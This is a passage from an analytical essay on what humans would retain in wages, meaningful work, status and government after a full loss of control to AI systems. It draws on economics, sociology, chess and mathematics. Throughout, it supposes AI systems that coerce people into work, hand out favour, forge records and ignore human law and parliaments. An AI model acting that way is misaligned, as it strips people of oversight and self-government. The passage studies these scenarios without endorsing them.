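But planters couldn't copy a skilled blacksmith overnight. They depended on the slaves they had, who could work slowly, break tools, run away or revolt. People whom AI systems forced to work might have the same kind of leverage, as long as the systems couldn't easily replace them. If the systems had no use for human labour, people would lose that leverage and be more like horses after tractors replaced them on farms.

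### Wages when compute can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) works out what would happen to wages if the supply of compute kept growing and AI could, with enough of it, do every kind of paid work. People might still do some jobs, because compute is limited at any one time and may be better used on other work.

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its value. Possible examples are producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays limited. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and thinks academic economics may be another.

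In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. For example, if only people supplied energy, the rest of the economy would outgrow the energy supply, and shifting compute to energy production would become worthwhile. People may keep working alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

Wages then depend on how much compute a person saves. Suppose a computer needs 5 units of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping and 20 units to do an hour of plumbing. Someone who can do both should be a plumber, because an hour of their plumbing frees 20 units for other uses. In a competitive market, they would earn what those 20 units could produce and no more, because employers would otherwise use the compute instead. Supplementary work done only by people would pay less than the compute needed to do it could produce, or machines would already be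 doing it.

If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Today, people and computers mostly make each other more productive. In this equation they simply add up. Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as compute grows. If human work is worth 100 units and *A* is 1, the results are:

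| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1.0% |

Total wages are the same in every row. Workers haven't become poorer, but nearly all of the economy's gains have gone to the owners of compute.

This could require a very large expansion of computing. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a human brain, and about 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers together. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But an AI system may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, and Restrepo cites a long-run limit for computers of about 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second.

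The transition to this outcome could be smooth or rough, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, machines take over gradually and total wages rise along the way. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, people with a skill that machines still lack may earn a large premium, then lose it abruptly when someone finds a method.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so workers as a group must earn at least that much. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would also need land and would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, because people own the land as well as their labour. After a full loss of control, both parts of this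 argument could fail, because people might not own the land and could withdraw into a zone of their own only if the AI systems let them.

### Having a job and being able to eat

Economists often reassure worried workers with the principle of comparative advantage, which in the example of Freedonia and Sylvania made trade worthwhile for both countries even though one was better at everything. But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, the principle shows who should do which task, not what anyone will earn. Suppose a person's best option is a task that a computer could do for 20 cents an hour. The person should do that task, but nobody will pay them more than 20 cents an hour for it. After a ten-hour day they would have $2, which may not buy enough food.

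The same post gives figures that support Yudkowsky's point about horses. Since 1890, their number has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide and by 90 per cent in Europe.

If only humans can do the work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI would remove this floor. Wages could then fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. If computers and solar panels competed with farms for land, food might also become more expensive while wages fell. The post puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three within a century. These are one writer's guesses, and they concern only wages, so people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments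 or charity.

The argument from comparative advantage also depends on employers being able to add a person to a team easily. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a case in which people are still better at the tasks but AI systems are better at coordinating. In the model, adding people to a firm improves its skills but worsens its coordination, and coordination matters more as the firm grows. Very large AI firms eventually undercut the small human ones. Human employers disappear, and wages fall to whatever people could get outside the AI firms.

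Patel raised a similar problem in a 2026 interview with Trammell and another economist, Alex Imas. AI systems might think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't read. Trammell agreed that a person who did even a tenth of a job might slow down or spoil the rest of it. So a person could have a comparative advantage and still not be worth employing.

Human work might not disappear quickly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep some value as "verifiers of last resort", who check AI output because mistakes can be harmful. But it calls this advantage precarious because AI will also get better at checking. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) argues that the total amount of human work can shrink while the remaining jobs stay valuable. High pay for a few specialists would therefore be weak evidence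 about everyone else's prospects.

### Work that has to be human

The best argument that paid human work will last is that customers sometimes want a person to do it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and clergy, whose attention is part of what people pay for. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas.

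Imas expects the sector to grow as people get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. As food became cheap, people could only eat so much, so they spent what they saved on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, people may spend what they save on one another's company and skill. In an experiment with art prints, Imas and a colleague found that people valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy, compared with 21 per cent more for a print made with AI.

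Patel objected that only humans have this preference, not the machines that build factories for other machines. People who earn money from one another will also spend some of it on machine-made goods, and little of that money will return to the human economy. Trammell added that a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected people to run out of uses for horses, yogurt and yurts, and to spend all their extra wealth on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

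The disagreement depends on how much of their income people spend on one another's services. Suppose machines produce 100 units, people receive 1 unit of it as an allowance, and they spend half of all their income on one another's services. Those services are then worth 1 unit, and the labour share is about 1 per cent. If they spend nine-tenths instead, the services are worth 9 units and the labour share is about 8 per cent. Imas could therefore be right that paid work survives, even if people control none of what the machines produce. But Imas was writing about an economy with rich human customers, and said in the interview that there was no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans.

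Like the laundry in Radford's camp, this work would be real, but it wouldn't give the workers any influence over the systems that supplied the allowance.

### Idle rulers and busy prisoners

Restrepo's model removes the need for human labour, but not human ownership or government. Many English landowners in the eighteenth century never did paid work, and they ran the country. Citizens who owned the compute, or who voted on how to use it, could likewise stop working and stay in control. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the proceeds, or treating compute as a public resource like land. Both proposals assume that people can still direct their government.

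Restrepo's examples of possible bottlenecks, however, include decision-making, policing and national security. If machines did all of that work, human owners would depend on them to carry out orders. The landowners depended on soldiers and magistrates in the same way, but these were people who needed an income and could be replaced by others. The model doesn't address whether the machines would obey, because it assumes a competitive market in which everyone's property is secure.

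Conversely, people can lose control and still work, as galley slaves and the prisoners who turned the crank did. AI systems in Bales's "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to subdue people but too weak to do without them, might force them to work. Stronger systems might offer token jobs to keep people content, perhaps with offices, deadlines and promotions. So the sight of people going to work every morning wouldn't show whether humans were in charge.

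### What work gives besides pay

Token jobs might be worth having if people need work for reasons other than money. *The Philosophy of Work* lists four things that a good job now provides: goods and services, income, sociability and significance. Machines could produce the goods and services, and an allowance could replace the income. Ruan adds that work gives people skills, bargaining power and a structure for their time, and argues that losing paid tasks is different from losing a role that others value. Bargaining power would be the hardest of these to replace after a full loss of control, since people would have nothing left to withhold.

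A famous early study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. The social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there in the early 1930s. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. The researchers also timed people in the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost their jobs too, but still had households to run.

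*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman in Marienthal who said that going back to the factory would make her happy, and not only because of the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". But people there had become poor as well as idle, so the Marienthal study couldn't show how much of their misery came from the lack of work.

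Hussam and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. About three-quarters of a million Rohingya had fled there from massacres in Myanmar in 2017, and the law barred them from formal jobs. The researchers recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly assigned the 149 blocks where they lived to one of three groups for eight weeks:

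| Group | Blocks | What participants did | Average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | Answered a short weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 33 | Answered the same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 83 | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week | 450 taka ($5.30) |

The job was to walk around the block four times a day and use a picture sheet, which required no reading, to record what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day. With 450 taka a week, a refugee could consume at least twice as much as normal.

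The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The same amount of cash without work raised it by only 0.06, which could have been due to chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is hard to fake a good result to please an employer.

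After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week, at a wage that might be zero. The published version by Hussam and colleagues reports that 66 per cent were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for free. The earlier working paper reports that about 70 per cent would work for nothing, and that 55 per cent would do so even if they could instead earn 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had saved, by answering a short survey.

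### Does the work have to matter?

These results don't show whether, in a world that doesn't need human labour, people would benefit from any regular task or only from one they think is useful. The refugees' employer told them that aid organisations needed better information about life in the camps, and nobody in the experiment did the same job while believing it was pointless.

Hussam and colleagues found that workers felt worse with each day since they had last worked, so the activity seems to have mattered as well as the title. A printed schedule made no difference, and neither did having been especially idle beforehand. There was little sign that the benefit came from serving the community. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families, and it differed by sex. Men rated themselves higher within the family if they worked and lower if they only received cash, while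 women rated themselves higher in both cases.

The families received the same money either way, so the men apparently rose in their own eyes because they had earned it. This gives some hope that token jobs could replace real ones, although the men had reason to think that their job was real. If everyone knew that AI systems had invented the job to cheer the men up, the wage might feel like the cash payment.

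Belief also mattered in an experiment that the psychologist Dan Ariely and colleagues published in 2008. They paid students to assemble Lego figures, at a rate that fell with each figure. Some students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next one. On the same pay scale, the first group built about eleven figures on average and the second about seven. The figures on the desk were no use to anyone either, so people may need only a little encouragement to feel that their effort counts. But the task was short and paid little, so the result is weak evidence of how anyone would feel after twenty years.

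Restrepo thinks work has given people the sense that others would miss them. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the model's world "we would not be missed." This is true of the economy but less obviously true of families. If a grandmother stopped cooking Sunday lunch, the people who came for it would miss her, even if a machine could cook a better one. The Rohingya results suggest that being valued at home is a large part of what work provides. They can't show how far this depends on a wider world in which earning a living is normal and respected.

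### Could games replace work?

Some philosophers would welcome the loss of most jobs. John Danaher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the world of work "structurally bad" because it makes life worse for many people and is very hard to reform. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he proposed that people could flourish by playing games, including in virtual worlds, and by pursuing skills for their own sake.

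In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which machines provided everything, and argued that games would be the only thing left to do. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole more easily by carrying it there, but golf is only possible if players choose not to.

Automation can't make games pointless in the way it makes jobs pointless, because a game's value to the player comes from playing it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play and watch chess. Games would also give people control in a small area, even if they had lost all control over civilisation, since a chess player sets a goal, tries to reach it and sees the result. But today's chess players also have jobs, elections and other things that matter outside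 the game, so their enjoyment is weak evidence about a life of only games. In Marienthal, people with empty days did less of what they had once enjoyed, though poverty and worry may explain much of that.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sufficiently advanced technology could make much of what we do outside work unnecessary too. A pill could replace exercise, and a machine might bring up children more skilfully than their parents. Bostrom suggested that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also take on purposes that only they could fulfil. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, for example, a better singer can't take your place. Such purposes are much like Imas's relational work without the pay, and they seem a better substitute for a job than golf because somebody else wants the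 result.

Suits himself wasn't sure that people could bear to live by games alone. In his utopia, a man named John Striver gets bored and takes up carpentry, and William Seeker goes back to doing science, although machines can build any house and have already answered every question. Both are really playing games. The Grasshopper, the book's main character, then has a vision of what happens when such people realise this. They decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, and persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they pass laws against the computers. After a while everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival, and without the computers they are. People who had fully lost control could deceive themselves in the same way, but they couldn't get rid of the computers, so machines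 would still supply what they needed to live.

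## Would there still be status?

Status looks easier to keep than work or property, because people can rank themselves against one another even in a village or a prison. In Suits's utopia, machines could easily beat the best golfer, but her neighbours might still admire her, envy her or ask her for lessons. Some kinds of rank, however, depend on more than comparison with other people.

### Honour, prestige and position

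The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), separated status from class. People's class depends on what they can sell in a market, such as land or labour. Their status is the honour, high or low, that others attach to them, so a bankrupt count may have higher status than a rich butcher. People with similar honour form a status group, which shares a way of life and often keeps outsiders away by refusing to marry or dine with them.

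Status requires very little influence over the wider world. If people all lived on the same allowance from AI systems and had nothing to sell, they would have no classes in Weber's sense, but they could still maintain status distinctions by refusing to dine with each other.

*The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, distinguishes dominance, which is rank taken by force or threat, as among chimpanzees, from prestige, which is rank that others freely grant for valued skill or knowledge. The paper explains prestige as an exchange. People learn largely by copying, so young hunters offer a very good hunter praise, gifts and help in return for the chance to watch him closely. Newcomers who can't yet judge hunters look for whoever has a crowd around him.

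In an experiment that Joey Cheng and colleagues published in 2013, small groups of students had to agree which equipment would matter most for survival on the Moon. Members whom the others rated as dominant or prestigious both influenced the decision, though the dominant ones were less well liked.

Dominance requires power over someone, though it can be as limited as a child's power over a younger brother. People could keep that kind of power after a full loss of control, unless AI systems stepped in every time someone made a threat, which would end dominance among humans.

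Prestige needs people who can give or withhold admiration, and someone with a skill that others benefit from. The second requirement is more fragile. If a machine taught hunting better than any hunter, learners would have no reason to defer to hunters in exchange for their company, and prestige would no longer serve the purpose that Henrich and Gil-White proposed for it. People might still admire skilled hunters, just as they still like sugar when they have plenty to eat.

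People can have a higher or lower position as long as they can be compared. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, which are worth having partly because other people don't have them, such as a top job or a cottage with an empty beach. He wrote, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". Neither economic growth nor AI could give everyone the best position.

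Some people say they would give up income to rank above others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked staff and students at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. The choice was hypothetical, but the result suggests that abundance wouldn't end competition for status.

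### Competing at Versailles

Losing power can even make people compete harder over rank. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued this about the French nobility under Louis XIV and his successors in *The Court Society* (1969). Great nobles had once kept fortresses and private troops and could make war on the king. After their last serious revolt failed in 1653, many came to depend on royal pensions and offices and spent much of their time at court.

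At the French court, getting the king out of bed was a ceremony. Groups of courtiers entered the bedroom in a fixed order, and handing him his shirt was a great honour. Elias retells a story from the court of Marie Antoinette, in which a lady was about to give the queen her chemise when a woman of higher rank walked in, so the chemise had to change hands. It changed hands again when someone of still higher rank arrived, while the queen stood naked and shivering.

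Courtiers complained about the rituals, but anyone who stopped would lose status to those who continued. Courtiers had to spend for a similar reason. The Duke of Richelieu gave his son a purse of money so that he could learn to spend like a great lord. When the boy brought it back full, his father threw it out of the window.

Louis XIV could raise or lower a courtier's rank with a glance, and according to Norbert Elias, he used this power to keep the nobles watching each other. People who lived on what AI systems gave them might compete for rank in much the same way, since there would be little else left to win.

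But Elias probably exaggerated how much the nobles had lost. The historian Jeroen Duindam, in *Myths of Power* (1994), argued that great nobles kept a good deal of power and that the king needed their cooperation. They commanded regiments, governed provinces and found posts for their followers. A duke who competed to hold the king's shirt was also competing for time with the king, who could make the duke's nephew a colonel. If humans lost all control, there would be no such prizes, so the rivalry might be less fierce than it was at Versailles.

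### Chess without the best players

Human chess is better evidence that rank can survive on its own. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat anyone. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. The best programs rate at least 700 points higher, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Under the standard formula, a player who is 700 points behind should expect to score

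1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>700/400</sup>) ≈ 0.017

points per game, or fewer than two points in a hundred games.

Chess remains popular even though programs play it far better than people do. The largest chess website, Chess.com, passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, about twice as many as in late 2022, though many of them are idle. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Netflix reported that 62 million households watched *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess player, in its first four weeks in 2020. Few people watch the games that programs play against each other.

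Chess grandmasters have kept their prestige even though players can learn more from a program than from them. Henrich and Gil-White's account might have led us to expect otherwise, but people seem to admire the skill even when they no longer need to copy it.

Rank among human chess players depends on keeping computers out of their games, because a championship means something only if spectators believe that humans chose the moves. In 2022 Carlsen left a tournament after losing to a teenager he suspected of getting help from a computer. Nobody produced proof, but the dispute lasted a year.

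### Why Lee Sedol stopped

The Korean Go player Lee Sedol, one of the strongest ever, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired from professional play three years later, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was 36, which is old for a top Go player, and he had a long-running dispute with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

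Chess fans don't count programs as competitors, much as sprinters don't count cars, while Lee Sedol did count AlphaGo as one. Neither view is mistaken, because nothing about chess or Go determines who belongs in the ranking. But Lee had learned Go as an art in which the best players found the best moves, and being the best human player is little comfort to someone who wants to understand the game most deeply.

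Other professionals kept playing, and their play improved. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players since 1950 and found that their decisions became markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. The players also tried more new moves, and their new moves were better than before.

### What mathematicians compete for

Mathematicians, unlike chess players, have made things that other people needed. Their theorems are useful to other mathematicians and occasionally to engineers, and until 2026 only people could prove the hard ones. Mathematicians' status therefore came from what they contributed as well as from how they compared with each other, so their reaction to AI is more informative than that of chess players.

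In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he expected to prove any future theorems for "enjoyment or edification", not because anyone needed him to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as saying that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned". Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

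On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". Aaronson saw two consolations for her: everyone else who cared about clearly stated problems was "now in the same boat", and the conjecture was true, as she had always believed when many colleagues doubted it.

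The second consolation is a small-scale version of the case for relative status. If every rival has lost the same thing, their ranking needn't change. But in mathematics, the ranking came largely from who had proved what first. David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes how strong the incentive to be first was. He had already left academia and founded a start-up when he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, without a proof, hoping a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's reason to write it up.

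Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that journals, prizes, promotions and the rules of priority all assumed that proofs were scarce. Matt Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes how this system breaks down in hiring. Committees used the prestige of a journal to judge a paper, and the paper to judge its author's ability. If an AI system may have done most of the proof, the paper is weak evidence of the author's ability.

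Several mathematicians therefore want to honour different things. Tao would put less weight on being first and more on explaining, checking and absorbing results into the standard theory. He suggests that a result should be published only if its authors can give a clear, expert talk about it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) predict the end of an "ownership culture" built on being first, and would hire people partly on their talks, discussions and oral examinations. In a passage that Neal McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, they compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, and gold can no longer serve as currency because anyone can make it.

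Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also uses gold as an example, to answer the accusation that mathematicians are moving the goalposts. If someone discovered alchemy, nobody would call appraisers hypocrites for lowering their valuations of gold the same day. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance depends on what people value. Braverman calls humans "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased", whereas Lee Sedol saw himself as such a runner.

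Explaining may not stay scarce for long, however. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof took 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which no human has read through. McBurnett reports that Anthropic staff and Claude then rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, and that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems had written at his direction. McBurnett finds this hopeful, and it is for anyone who wants to understand the proof. But mathematicians who hope to earn their standing by explaining things may find that AI has made this easy too.

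People might still admire the person behind an idea. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu wrote that she marvels at "the human brains that came up with these beautiful ideas", and that AI-generated mathematics gives her less awe and joy. She wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, but she accepted that many people would.

AI companies "cannot automate the social assignment of meaning", according to *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). This is right in one sense, since a machine can't make mathematicians admire a theorem by calling it beautiful. But it can influence what they notice. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help, and asked an AI system to collect claims scattered through it. If people depend on AI systems to tell them which results deserve attention, those systems will strongly influence who is admired.

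Mathematicians still run their departments and journals, so they can try to change what earns credit. If humans lost all control, mathematicians could change this only among themselves. Members of a seminar could still honour their best speaker, but they could no longer offer her a job that shaped what anyone else did.

### Privileges without functions

Alexis de Tocqueville gave a more pessimistic account of what happens to a group that has lost its function. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he asked why French peasants hated feudal privileges so much, when peasants in much of Germany were still serfs and put up with more. He argued that German lords still governed, whereas French nobles had largely stopped. French nobles had once kept order, judged disputes and looked after the poor, but by the eighteenth century royal officials did most of this. The nobles kept their tax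 exemptions, hunting rights and dues, and peasants resented these privileges because the nobles no longer governed in return.

Elias and Tocqueville described the same nobility. As nobles lost independent power, they became more absorbed in rank at court, while in the villages their rank lost its justification. Bad harvests and a bankrupt state also helped bring about the revolution of 1789, so Tocqueville's argument explains the resentment better than it explains the timing.

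Academic mathematicians could end up in the nobles' position if they kept their posts and titles after machines took over their work. Braverman argues that they would have a new function. In his view, people can't govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everybody just accepts the machines' answers, so society needs many people who can follow the mathematics. He adds that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so employing them is cheap.

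The argument about governing is a good one while people govern, but it would no longer apply after a full loss of control. A professor's title would then be more like a count's. Whether others resented it would probably depend on whether it left them worse off. People who don't play chess lose nothing when someone becomes a grandmaster, but a professor who got a larger house than the neighbours for work that nobody used would be closer to Tocqueville's nobles.

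### Human involvement as a luxury

Like Imas, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect people to spend more on human work once machine-made things are cheap. Their paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predicts that verified human involvement will become a luxury good, meaning one on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. They expect human creators to find their value in "status, human connection, and coordination". They also expect demand for records of origin that are hard to forge, since buyers often can't tell handmade objects from machine-made ones.

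Chess fits this prediction, and so do the art prints in Imas's experiment, which gained more value from being unique if a human had made them. Yu's remark about the album is a reason for caution, because many customers may not care who wrote the songs.

More seriously, the prediction assumes people still have money to spend. By definition, luxuries take up a smaller share of spending when people get poorer. If a full loss of control left people with little, they would cut back on human-made things first. AI systems that owned nearly everything would have no evident reason to buy these things.

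A small luxury market could still exist among people on allowances. Suppose a thousand villagers each get 100 units a year, and their only violinist can play at 20 parties a year. The price rises until only 20 hosts will pay it, say 10 units a party. She earns 200 units on top of her allowance, which gives her three times what anyone else started with. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued similarly in 1974 that the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain could become rich from an equal starting point if a million fans each chose to pay 25 cents to see him.

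So equal allowances can still lead to inequality and fame. But the violinist's fee only moves units from one villager to another, and it would probably fall if the systems halved the allowance. Luxuries now signal wealth, but having her at a party would show that the hosts really wanted music, since they would have no more money than their neighbours.

It would also become harder to verify from a distance who did or made something. Guests at a party can see who is playing the violin, but if AI systems kept the records of who made what, anyone relying on those records would have to trust the systems not to forge them.

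### Favour from AI systems

Besides setting the allowance, AI systems could affect people's rank by giving some of them better houses or more of the systems' time and attention. People might then compete for the systems' favour, as courtiers once competed for a king's.

Baker retells a story from the poet Rumi, which his colleague Mohammad Ghomi had recalled. A poor bedouin finds a puddle of rainwater in the desert and carries a jug of it to the caliph in Baghdad. The caliph has the jug filled with gold and has the man shown the river Tigris on his way home. The gold would raise the bedouin's status among his own people, but the caliph wasn't paying for the water, which he didn't need. Favour from AI systems might similarly change people's relative status without depending on anything they had contributed.

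Whether this would still be status among humans depends on how other people respond. If AI systems scored everyone and people gave way to high scorers, copied them and hoped to marry them, the scores would confer status in Weber's sense, even though a machine had assigned them. If nobody cared about the scores, they would be like rosettes at a dog show, which the other dogs ignore. Louis decided much of the courtiers' rank, but it was status because other nobles deferred to it, for example by stepping aside at the door.

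Favour from outsiders can also bring fear without respect. In south-eastern Nigeria, British officials issued warrants that made certain men chiefs over Igbo communities, most of which had never had chiefs. These men sat as judges and could make people work. Their dominance depended on a foreign power, but they had very little prestige, and many of their neighbours despised them. In 1929 tens of thousands of women rose against the warrant chiefs and a new tax they feared, and forced many of the chiefs to give up their caps of office. Colonial forces killed about fifty women, but the government then reformed the system.

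People who had fully lost control to AI systems could still despise the systems' favourites and refuse to eat with them. But they could not make the systems withdraw their favour, whereas the women in Nigeria partly succeeded in getting favour withdrawn. The systems might also change whom people admired. Prestige would then no longer be freely given, although it might feel the same.

Louis and the British both had reason to choose favourites because they needed some of their subjects to help control the others. AI systems that didn't need human help would not have that reason. They might still hand out rank to keep people busy, or they might leave people to rank one another by skills such as golf or singing.

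## Would there still be government?

A government that builds a dam steers society, because it changes where people live and how they get electricity. It has effective authority if the villagers in the valley generally leave when officials tell them to. It has legitimacy if it has a right to give that order, a right that a gang with the same bulldozers would lack. The country governs itself if its people, including the villagers, had a say in who made the decision.

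AI systems could do the steering, for example by building a dam, or many systems with narrow aims could shape events without anything directing the whole. Effective authority requires people to follow directives, but AI systems could issue them. Self-government by definition requires the governed to govern, so if AI systems ruled us, they might be self-governing, but we would not be. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy requires human rulers.

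People have already begun to hand some government decisions to AI. Albania's government announced that an AI avatar would choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025). The aim was to remove corrupt officials from the process. This is delegation as long as Albanians can vote out the ministers and the ministers can switch off the avatar.

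### Law that has no effect

A hanging is an execution rather than a murder only if some rule makes it so. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen traced where such rules get their validity. The judge's sentence is valid because a criminal statute provides for it, the statute because a legislature passed it, and the legislature's acts because a constitution allows them. The chain ends at a first constitution that no earlier rule authorised. Lawyers presuppose that people ought to behave as it prescribes, and Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm.

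In Kelsen's theory, a legal order is valid only while people by and large obey and apply it. He compared this to the way a man must have been born to be alive but must also eat to stay alive, although eating and living are different things. A single law can remain valid even if people often break it, but if the constitution as a whole loses its effect, every law made under it loses its validity.

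In "The Foundations of a Legal System", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set two conditions for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey its rules, for whatever reason. Officials must also share a standard for identifying the law, such as "what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law", and criticise one another for departing from it.

Hart was slightly less dismissive than Kelsen of legal systems that are no longer in force. He thought it usually pointless, but not meaningless, to ask what is valid under one. Teachers of Roman law ask such questions to make the subject vivid, and a Russian exile might still claim an estate under the Tsar's rules of inheritance. Under the threefold test, the exile's concept of a valid claim still makes sense but has almost no use.

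Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), held that a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities is "their ability to secure coordination". A council of sages whom nobody follows can't coordinate anyone, so it doesn't serve the main purpose of a political authority. In a 1919 lecture, Max Weber made power part of the definition of the state, describing it as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. By "legitimate" he meant that people regarded the use of force as legitimate.

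Suppose AI systems run the power stations, the factories and the police, and a human parliament forbids them to build in a certain valley.

1. The systems build there anyway. The ban is still valid under Kelsen's test, since laws can survive a breach.
2. The systems also ignore laws on land, energy and weapons whenever it suits them. Human law is now ineffective over most of what it claims to regulate, so the legal order as a whole fails his test.
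3. Human judges still accept the constitution as their common standard, as Hart required of officials. But his other condition fails, because those who do most of what the law is about don't obey it.
4. Parliament can't coordinate anything that the systems oppose, so it has lost what Raz thought chiefly justified a political authority.
5. The systems control the police, so parliament isn't in charge of a state in Weber's sense either.

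A smaller legal system covering matters such as marriage, theft and noisy neighbours might pass the tests of both Kelsen and Hart, because people could keep obeying its laws and human judges could keep applying them. But AI systems could free any prisoner or cancel any divorce, so it would last only as long as they did not interfere.

The systems might go further and enforce human law themselves. Kelsen's account of revolutions suggests that this law would then be their own. A revolution usually abolishes the constitution and a few political statutes. Kelsen argued that the other laws are then valid only if the new constitution has adopted them, much as German states once adopted Roman law, so he thought it was wrong to say that they "remain" valid. On this account, if AI systems took over France and enforced the French civil code word for word, the code would be valid only because their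 new legal order had adopted it.

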